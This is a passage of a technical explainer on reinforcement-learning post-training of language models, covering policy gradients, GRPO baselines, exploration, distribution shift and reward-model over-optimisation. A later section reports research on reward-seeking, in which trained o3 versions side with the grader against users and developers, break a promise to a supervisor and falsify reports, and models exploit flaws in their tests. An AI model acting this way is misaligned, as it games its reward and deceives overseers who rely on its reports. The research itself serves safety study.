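# Training language models on their own samples: exploration, distribution shift and unstable policy-gradient runs

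## How a language model is trained on its own samples

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of existing text. Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages, which are together called post-training. In it, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model and a new batch of prompts.

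The model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over next tokens and therefore over whole responses. A response sampled during training is called a rollout. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a model of half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic, with 16 new questions per update and eight rollouts per question. Over 100 updates, the model trained only on its own answers, 12,800 in total. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran the same loop on a model of 30 billion weights, and their experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

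For qualities such as helpfulness or tone, developers collect human judgements of which answer is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The prediction is then used as the reward. For mathematics, code and structured output, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes this checker as comparing final answers, running tests or applying a parser, and usually returning 1 or 0. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed runs, contrasts the two as a learned judge and a program. The program is more dependable, but only for what it checks, and many tasks have no such program. In both cases the optimiser needs only the number and never has to differentiate through whatever produced it, so even a unit test can serve as a training signal.

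### From scores to a gradient

Write x for the prompt, y for a response and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The quantity to maximise is the average reward

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. There are far too many to list, so the trainer needs a form of the gradient that it can estimate from a handful of samples. The reward of a given response does not depend on the weights. Only π does, and since ∇log π = ∇π / π,

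∇J = Σ R ∇π = Σ π R ∇log π = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ],

where E is the average over responses sampled from π. This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The term ∇log π(y | x), the score, is the direction in which to move the weights so that response y becomes more probable. The recipe is then to sample some responses, multiply each score by the reward, average, and take a step in that direction. The name began as an acronym, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) spells out: the reward increment equals a nonnegative factor (the learning rate) times an offset reinforcement (the reward minus some reference value) times a characteristic eligibility (the score).

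Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits into one term per token, and every term is multiplied by the same reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is zero until the token that ends the response. The reward doesn't distinguish the sound steps of a long proof from the faulty one. The gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy.

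### Baselines and groups

The offset in Williams's acronym is the usual remedy for the noise. The trainer subtracts a baseline b from the reward, and the difference is the advantage: positive for a rollout that did better than the reference value, negative for one that did worse. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because the extra term is

E[ b ∇log π ] = b Σ π ∇log π = b Σ ∇π = b ∇(Σ π) = b ∇1 = 0.

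Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument works only if b does not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from. It may depend on the prompt, and Han and Hu note that it may also depend on other responses to the same prompt.

A small example shows how a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, A (reward 1) and B (reward 0), and the policy has a single weight, the log-odds of A. If A has probability 0.25, its score is 0.75 and the score of B is -0.25. Without a baseline, a sample of A contributes 0.75 to the gradient and a sample of B contributes nothing, for an average of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, wrong answers also contribute to the gradient: a sample of A contributes 0.5625 and a sample of B contributes 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but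 the variance falls from about 0.105 to about 0.047.

The average reward is not always the best baseline, however. If A has probability 0.8, subtracting 0.8 raises the variance in this toy problem ninefold. More generally, a baseline is useful because it protects against arbitrary offsets in the reward. Suppose A has probability 0.25 and the checker gave rewards of 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0. The expected gradient would stay the same, but without a baseline each sample would contribute either 8.25 or -2.5, and these large contributions would mostly cancel on average.

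Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) normally trains another network, a value model, to predict the reward from the text so far. Zheng and colleagues report finding it inherently difficult to obtain reliable value models for language. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) doesn't use a value model. It samples a group of rollouts on the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. For example, a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

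| | Reward | Minus group mean | Minus mean of the other three | Minus group mean, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct rollout | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Each wrong rollout | 0 | -0.25 | -0.33 | -0.58 |

The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which violates the condition on b, but the effect is small. Han and Hu show that the result equals the leave-one-out version, which does satisfy the condition, multiplied by (G - 1)/G for a group of size G. Here that factor is 3/4, which matches the table, and it has the same effect as scaling the learning rate.

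Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each prompt gets. Bay and Yearick prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the update from one prompt is the average score of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by σ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards) if the trainer divides and by σ² if it does not. With eight rollouts, a prompt that yields one correct answer gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split prompt under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. The division therefore shifts weight towards very hard and very easy prompts. In both versions, a group whose rewards are all equal has σ = 0 and contributes nothing. Some trainers discard such groups, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this selection biases the advantages of the remaining groups. Dividing by σ rescales this bias but does not remove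 it.

### Old samples, entropy and divergence

The E in the REINFORCE gradient is an average over samples from the policy being trained. Zheng and colleagues call training on-policy when the policy that sampled the responses is identical to the one being trained, and off-policy when the two differ. Strictly, a batch is on-policy for only one update, because the update changes the policy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that policy-gradient methods rely on new samples after every step. But sampling is slow, so trainers often split a large batch into several updates or let sampling run ahead of training. In both cases, they end up training on samples from a slightly older policy μ.

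The standard correction is the importance ratio, the probability that the policy being trained gives a token divided by the probability it had when sampled:

w = π(token) / μ(token).

Weighting each sample by w turns averages over μ into averages over π. In the toy case, suppose an update raises the probability of A from 0.25 to 0.40. Then w is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for A and 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for B. A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, so the new policy's average reward is 0.40. The weighted average under the old policy is the same: 0.25 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.40.

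For a whole response, the exact ratio is the product of the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few rollouts can dominate the batch. Most implementations therefore weight each token by its own ratio. Han and Hu show that this gives an unbiased gradient of a surrogate objective, not of J, because each ratio corrects for the changed probability of its token but not of the text before it. Zheng and colleagues show that the two gradients are equal when π equals μ, so the surrogate's gradient is a reasonable approximation of J's only while the policies stay close. PPO and GRPO also clip, removing or capping a token's contribution once its ratio leaves a set range.

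Researchers disagree somewhat about how recent the samples must be. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the group-mean update without assuming anything about where the responses came from. The derivation starts from a loss on pairs of responses, which is zero when the policy has shifted probability between the two in proportion to their difference in reward. A single gradient step on this loss is the group-mean update. This explains why moderately old data can still work, but it doesn't mean that any data will. The same paper gives an example with three actions in which a badly chosen sampling distribution leads plain REINFORCE to a suboptimal policy.

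Two further quantities describe the state of a policy. Entropy measures how spread out its probabilities are:

H(π) = -Σ π(v) log π(v),

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens v. With natural logarithms, the toy policy has an entropy of 0.56 when A has probability 0.25 and 0.67 at 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two tokens. If training carries A on to 0.99, entropy drops to 0.06 and nearly every sample is the same. For a language model, trainers average this figure over the positions in sampled text.

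The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(v) log( π(v) / μ(v) ).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the importance ratio over samples from π. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Between the new toy policy and the old one, it is 0.4 × log 1.6 + 0.6 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.054. With the two policies swapped, it is 0.050, so the order matters. Many runs penalize drift in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from a frozen reference model, usually the model at the start of the run.

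### Why the data move

Supervised training uses the same score term. The trainer follows ∇log π for a written example answer, which is the REINFORCE update with the weight fixed at 1 and the response taken from a file. The file stays the same while the model changes, so the trainer can reuse it and compare the loss early and late in training on identical text. The file can also contain sentences the model would never have produced unaided, and training raises their probability. In reinforcement learning, the weight can be negative, so training can also lower the probability of the model's bad responses, but it can only use responses that the policy samples.

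Behaviour that the policy never samples therefore gets no direct reinforcement. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this with an all-or-nothing reward for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation in 3.5% of samples before reinforcement learning and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before reinforcement learning, and still did not afterwards. When supervised training first raised Qwen3-8B's rate to 43%, the same reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%.

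An update on sampled text also indirectly changes the probability of text that was never sampled, because all responses share one set of weights. Rewarding partly correct responses can therefore make fully correct ones more likely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition mathematics problem 4% of the time. Clay and colleagues raised this to 10% by training with an all-or-nothing reward, and to 92% with a reward for each correct intermediate step. They present this as teaching behaviour that the original model had almost no chance of producing, although it already solved the problem occasionally. They also tried the step-by-step reward on a version of the model whose success rate they had lowered to 0%. Its partial scores rose, but it never reached the answer.

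The source of the partial credit also matters. Clay and colleagues wrote theirs from a known solution. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four methods on a task that the base model never solved. Two of them estimate the value of intermediate steps from further rollouts by the model. All four stayed at zero, even though those two trained for about five times as long. Rollouts from a model that never succeeds provide no evidence of which steps lead to success. All four methods solved the task when the base model started at a success rate of about 20%.

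Every update also changes the data for the next one. In the toy problem, one GRPO step with a learning rate of 1 on the group 1, 0, 0, 0 raises the probability of A from 0.25 to 0.34. The chance that the next four rollouts all fail drops from 32% to 19%, so more of the later groups contain a success to reinforce. On tasks outside the training set, training can instead leave more prompts without any success. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and then tested it on prompts with explicit formatting and content constraints. The model's average success rate on these prompts rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded fell by 9.8 points. A later run on those constraints would start with more prompts that offer no success to reinforce. Each configuration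 had only one training run, though the same pattern appeared in a second model and on a second benchmark.

Training a model on its own samples can also change traits that the reward does not measure. Soubki and colleagues show that, for any trait that can be measured from a response, the change in its average level over an update exactly equals the covariance, across the old policy's responses, between the trait and the whole-response importance ratio of the new policy to the old. A trait spreads if the responses that show it become more probable for any reason, and a trait that no response shows cannot change. In their arithmetic runs, each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time, more often than a random guess among four options, ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation.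 Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) treats such selection as a safety problem, because the same pressures could make misaligned traits more common even when the reward does not target them.

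## Getting samples the model can learn from

With GRPO, a model learns from a prompt only when the rollouts on it get different rewards. If all 16 rollouts in a group fail, every reward equals the group mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all 16 succeed, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. In both cases the rewards don't change the weights, and the computing time used to generate the samples is wasted.

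A different baseline would not help much. Subtracting a fixed 0.5 would give each of 16 failures an advantage of -0.5, and the update would make those 16 responses less probable. But the failures don't show which responses should become more probable instead. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *R3L* that without enough successes to draw the freed probability toward them, it spreads across the vocabulary.

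If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, a group of n contains at least one success with probability 1 - (1 - p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, 16 rollouts contain a success about 15% of the time, and 512 rollouts about 99% of the time. A useful group must also contain a failure, so the chance of getting one is

1 - pⁿ - (1 - p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
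|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) multiplies this chance by n to get the average number of rollouts that contribute to the gradient. At a 1% success rate, the average is 2.4 rollouts when n is 16 and 509 when n is 512.

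A larger group makes it more likely that a given update will include some successes, but it does not increase the average number of successes per sample. At a 1% success rate, one group of 512 and 32 groups of 16 each yield about five successes in total on average.

### How slowly a rare answer grows

Even with enough rollouts to estimate the gradient exactly, a rare answer grows slowly. Take again the policy with two possible answers, where A is correct and has probability p, and the single weight θ is the log-odds of A. The average reward J is then simply p. The softmax, the function that turns weights into probabilities, has the slope dp/dθ = p(1 - p), so this is also the gradient of J. A step with learning rate η therefore changes θ by ηp(1 - p) on average, and to first order the change in p is

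Δp ≈ p(1 - p) × Δθ = η p²(1 - p)².

The factor p(1 - p) affects the change in p twice. It sets the size of the step in θ, which is small because A rarely appears in the samples. It also sets how far p moves in response, which is small because the softmax is nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1. The change in p is 0.0625η at p = 0.5 and 0.000098η at p = 0.01, about 640 times smaller. With a learning rate of 1, A needs about 52 updates to go from 1% to 2%, and only about 58 more to reach 50%.

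When groups are large, dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, replaces one factor of p(1 - p) with its square root, which reduces the ratio from 640 to about 127. Prompts also share weights in a real model, so progress on one problem can speed up progress on another. The toy policy still gives a reason to be patient with hard problems, because a success rate can be growing steadily in relative terms while the reward curve looks flat.

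### How many rollouts per prompt

Every extra rollout on a prompt uses budget that could have paid for more prompts or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of rollouts as

C = B × n × M,

where B is the number of prompts per update, n the group size and M the number of updates. With a million rollouts and 32 prompts per update, groups of 8 allow about 3,900 updates, while groups of 512 allow 61. To find out which division works best, they spent about 120,000 hours of computing on H200 GPUs.

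Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, which they sorted by how often the model solved them in 16 attempts before training. The easy set had 6,000 problems with success rates of 30% to 60%. The hard set had 5,000 problems that the model solved at most once. They varied B from 32 to 1,024 and n from 8 to 2,048, and capped their product. They measured average accuracy on held-out problems of the same difficulty and, for each group size, fitted a curve of accuracy against rollouts spent. The best group size for a given budget is the one with the highest curve at that budget.

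Small groups improved fastest at first and then levelled off, while larger groups kept improving. The best group size therefore rose with the budget, up to a limit. On the easy set, with 32 prompts per update, groups of 512 were best at the largest budgets, and larger groups brought no further gain. On the hard set the limit was lower, and groups of 512 finished with worse accuracy than smaller ones. This is surprising, because a large group makes a success much more likely. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute it to problems that the model persistently fails. Large groups use many rollouts on these problems, whereas small groups leave budget for more updates on hard problems that the model already solves occasionally.

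Larger groups also helped in different ways on the two sets. On easy problems, they mainly raised the share of problems that the model solved in all four of four attempts, making it more reliable at what it could already do. On hard problems, they did more to raise pass@4, the share solved in at least one of four attempts. The two measures can favor different group sizes. On problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, larger groups kept raising pass@4 at high budgets, but the share solved in all four attempts was highest with groups of 64.

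In theory, small groups are better for training on a single problem. Averaging over n rollouts leaves the expected gradient unchanged and divides its variance by n. The bound on the remaining error after t updates then has one term proportional to 1/(nt) and another proportional to 1/t. The budget fixes nt, so only the second term can shrink, and shrinking it takes more updates with smaller groups. In practice, larger groups do better, which Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute to interference, where an update that helps one problem harms another through the shared weights. With groups of 8, some easy problems ended training with a success rate near zero, although the model had started at 30% or more on all of them. At equal compute, groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly.

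They also tested whether large groups help only because they give a more accurate baseline. They sampled 256 rollouts per prompt, computed the advantages from all of them, and trained on a random 64. This did about as well as ordinary groups of 64 and worse than training on all 256. They conclude that the main benefit is broader exploration. The experiment does rule out baseline accuracy as the explanation, but averaging over 256 rollouts also makes the gradient less noisy, and their standard recipe raises the learning rate with the batch size, so the gain can't safely be credited to exploration alone.

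The number of prompts per update mattered less than the group size. On the easy set, changing the group size moved held-out accuracy by 9.2%, while changing the number of prompts moved it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the effects were 3.1% and 2.2%, so those results determine the best setting only loosely. Larger groups also did better at high budgets with two other models and with PPO, but the size beyond which they stopped helping changed. With only 500 easy problems to train on, groups of 256 were best and groups of 512 overfitted. The figure of 512 comes from one model and one set of problems, so a new run needs its own small sweep.

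### Choosing prompts and reaching a first success

A trainer can avoid many useless groups by choosing prompts of suitable difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues sample several answers to each problem and keep the problems the model solves between 5% and 70% of the time. They repeat the measurement in later rounds, because a problem's difficulty changes as the model does.

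Another option is to filter after sampling, discarding groups whose rewards are all equal and sampling more until the batch is full. Shi and colleagues list DAPO, a variant of GRPO, among the methods that do this, and note that it takes considerable compute. With groups of 16, a prompt the model solves 1% of the time needs 6.7 groups on average, or about 108 rollouts, to produce a useful one. If the model solves the prompt 50% of the time, the first group is nearly always enough.

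Dropping equal-reward groups without replacing them doesn't reduce the amount of sampling. Their policy gradient is already zero, so dropping them affects only how the trainer averages over the batch and any other terms in the objective. In runs on hard problems, Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that combining a KL penalty with an entropy bonus made training unstable. Excluding equal-reward groups from those two terms reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. Removing both terms worked better, and their final recipe does not filter out equal-reward groups.

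Strict filtering can also discard problems that the model could have learned. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% yields no success in 128 attempts more than half the time. Cheng, Xie and colleagues selected a set of problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, and training did improve results on that set. However, training on those problems alone made the model much worse at easier ones. Mixing in easy problems largely prevented this but slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

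When a model almost never solves a problem, supervised training on written solutions can help it reach its first success. Chen and colleagues train the model on several solutions to each unsolved problem, some of them from the much larger model QwQ-32B, and move the problem into reinforcement learning once the model's success rate on it passes 5%. With a model of half a billion weights, the full method raised accuracy on held-out combinatorics and probability problems from 2.6% to 14.2%. GRPO reached 5.6% when it started from a model trained on the same total number of solutions but only one per problem. The full method also adjusts group sizes and merges separate runs, so the extra solutions per problem may not account for the whole difference. The method made no clear difference on a general reasoning benchmark.

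Shi and colleagues have the model correct its own failed attempts, in tasks where the environment returns information such as error messages. The model reads the feedback on a failed attempt, identifies the turn where it went wrong, and restarts from there with its own written advice in the prompt. The trainer then removes the advice and trains on the corrected attempt as if the model had produced it unaided. It leaves the turns before the restart out of the update, so that it doesn't penalize sound early steps for a later mistake. Performance improved by 5% to 52% relative to the baselines on household, shopping and science simulations and on mathematics. A drawback is that the corrections are off-policy data, because the model wrote them under a different prompt from the one used in training.

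Rewarding variety can also keep the model sampling an unsuccessful approach. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid et al., 2026) scores sets of responses by their average reward multiplied by the diversity of their strategies. A response's advantage depends on the scores of the sets that contain it. For example, in a group of four responses, two correct ones and a wrong one might use the same strategy, while a second wrong one uses another. If they are scored in pairs, with diversity 1 when the strategies differ and 0 when they match, the wrong response with the different strategy gets an advantage of +0.17, the other wrong one gets -0.17, and the two correct ones get 0. But if all the responses fail, every product is zero and the gradient vanishes again, so this method cannot produce a first success on its own.

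### New solutions or more reliable old ones

All of these updates start from sampled responses, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning ever takes a model beyond what it could already do. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt, but that the original model solved more problems when both models had many attempts. On this view, training makes the model more likely to produce solutions that it already samples, and some of the rarer ones are lost.

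An example with two problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@1024 falls. Suppose the original model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25.5%, and with 1,024 attempts per problem it almost certainly solves both. If training changes the success rates to 95% and 0.01%, average pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but average pass@1024 falls to about 55%.

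*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion, that sufficiently long training can widen the range of problems a model solves. This is plausible because the probability of a rare correct answer grows so slowly at first that a short run could end before any gain was visible. In the two-answer policy, with a learning rate of 1, that probability takes about 900 updates to rise from 0.1% to 1%, and only about 110 more to reach 50%.

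More recent results show that coverage can rise or fall. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task on which the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, Qwen's pass@1024 moved in opposite directions depending on whether the training data contained only mathematics or also included 5,000 coding problems.

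They then sampled 16 responses per question from Qwen before and after training, and used a language model to classify the strategies. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 original responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search. The original model may already have had these strategies, because one that it uses 4% of the time is missing from 16 samples about half the time. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage at a fixed number of attempts can grow or shrink merely because training changes how often the model uses each existing strategy.

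A further difficulty in experiments with natural text is that nobody knows exactly what the model learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, avoid this by using an artificial task, rewriting strings by rules, for which they know the full pretraining distribution. They find that reinforcement learning builds strategies out of simpler skills.

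Part of the dispute is about what counts as "new". A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so strictly speaking the original model can already produce any response, and training can never add one. In practice, a solution that the original model would produce once in a billion samples is new, because no one can draw enough samples to find it. Training can still reach it if the model samples pieces of the solution along the way and gets rewarded for them. The pass@k losses mean that a run can also make some solutions too rare for a later stage of training to find.

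### Traits that spread along with success

Selection can also make a trait more common when the reward ignores it, if responses with the trait are more often correct. Suppose 20% of responses have some trait, and that 60% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. If an update makes every correct response 1.5 times as probable, the wrong ones must fall to about 0.61 times their former probability. The share of responses with the trait then rises from 20% to 22.9%. This example applies the covariance rule of Soubki and colleagues.

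In the arithmetic experiment, models whose training hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time did not learn to follow wrong hints. The same rule held for 15 features of the internal activity of a two-billion-weight model trained on school mathematics. Features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker, mostly within the first five updates. The rule accounts for a change between two versions of a model, but it cannot forecast a whole run, because the correlations change as the model learns.

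*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward evaluates. A model that consistently avoided some behaviour during training could therefore, in principle, keep the reward from acting on that behaviour.

Van der Weij and colleagues want to identify the training pressures behind such changes. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses those pressures as quantities that researchers can measure and compare. One possible pressure is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it starts out very rare. A trick that exploits a bug in one test script is reinforced only by updates on tasks with that script, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward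 on any task. Spreading the same number of updates over more kinds of task therefore gives each trick fewer chances to be reinforced, while the general strategy has as many as before.

Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is hard to detect from outside because, when the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and one that pursues the intended goal can give the same answers and earn the same rewards. A group containing both kinds of rollout then gives neither an advantage. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set, the grader prefers one behaviour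 and the developers prefer the opposite; in the other, the preferences are swapped. If each copy then behaves as its supposed grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking in that setting.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The first tests used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and the law. When the documents put two of those other parties in conflict, the results changed comparatively little during the run, which suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

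In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more informative than either rate because both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

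Models trained to exploit flaws in their tests were also more reward-seeking. On one point of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The trend in o3 comes from a single run, and it was weak or mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues found that the results were not adequately explained by later versions merely being better at absorbing or recalling the documents. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and found no such effect. The two models differ in their data, training and developers, so the comparison does not show which feature of o3's training made it more attentive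 to its grader.

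## What shifts as the model learns, and what that breaks

Once a run has useful samples to learn from, training changes what the model writes, and this affects more than the reward. Each token depends on the text before it, so the model has to continue text unlike what it wrote earlier in the run. The grader receives responses unlike those its developers tested it on. Abilities that the run never exercises may also decay, because they depend on the same weights. Training on samples from the current policy gives the model practice at continuing its own text, and it usually preserves old abilities better than supervised training does. But it also moves the responses steadily away from those on which a learned grader is accurate.

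### Practice on the model's own text

In supervised training, the model only continues text from other writers, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a learner imitates an expert over T steps, and picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. When the learner acts alone, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can lead to unfamiliar situations, where every later step may go wrong too.

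For example, let ε be 0.1%. A learner that never recovers from its first mistake takes about 4.9 wrong steps out of 100 on average, and 18.8 out of 200. A learner that recovers at once averages 0.1 and 0.2. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps for the first learner and doubles it for the second.

Ross and colleagues get linear growth by training the learner on situations it reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation, adds those answers to the data and retrains. If the learner's error rate in these situations is ε, and one wrong action adds at most u to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the learner's total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. u is small if the expert could repair a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one mistake ruins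 everything after it, which makes the bound quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) confirms that, in the worst case, querying an expert does not improve on plain imitation, however many queries the learner makes.

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a search system that adds each passage it finds to its next query. A wrong passage therefore stays in every later query, and a system trained only on correct passages has never been trained on such queries. The expert labels that DAgger needs come directly from the known set of correct passages, which determines what to look for next from any query.

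Policy-gradient training also uses the model's own prefixes, but no expert supplies the right next token. It can therefore reinforce recovery from a mistake only when the model happens to recover during a rollout.

Errors do build up in practice. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measured this in a model that generates financial-market messages. It compared the model's continuations from 4,096 points in held-out data with the real continuations. The divergence was 3.1 times as large over the last 25 of 500 messages as over the first 25. A further training stage cut the accumulated excess by 26%.

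Supervised training does not always make error grow with sequence length, however. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that if some setting of the model's weights reproduces the source of the text exactly, the error in the distribution of whole sequences shrinks with the number of training sequences and need not grow with their length. This is compatible with the older bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed as length increases. If no setting reproduces the source, the error can grow with length even though a much better setting exists. They prove that every objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness, including those used in online imitation learning. Their result concerns matching a target distribution, so it doesn't cover training on a reward for the whole response.

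### Text that tools write

An agent that calls tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, has to continue text that neither it nor a human demonstrator wrote. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the contexts in such a run as a mixture,

d = (1 - α) d_text + α d_tool,

where α is the share of contexts that follow a tool call. This share grows during training, and the reference model often gives low probability to what the policy does in those contexts. Microsoft argues that this makes the updates erratic, because the variance of the gradient grows with the average square of π/π_ref, the policy's probability for an action divided by the reference model's.

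A few such contexts can account for much of that average. Suppose the policy gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each. If the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the average squared ratio over its samples is 1.04. If it gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the average is about 25. If 2% of contexts are like the second case and the rest are like the first, that 2% contributes about a third of the overall average.

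Microsoft looked for this effect in a small on-policy run with tools by tracking the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio per token. This value grew steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts, and the growth wasn't visible in the overall loss, reward or entropy. Constraining the tool outputs suppressed the growth, which is good evidence that the tools' text was responsible. However, the evidence is qualitative, and the proposed mechanism doesn't apply directly to PPO and GRPO, because their importance ratios compare the policy with the recent version that sampled the rollout rather than with a frozen reference model.

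### A grader trained on earlier responses

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons between responses from an early version of the policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike any it was trained on. The scores can then keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid collecting large numbers of human judgements, they used a reward model with six billion weights in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score. They used either PPO or best-of-n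 sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the small model scores highest.

They measured drift as d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and fitted two curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α - βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α - β log d).

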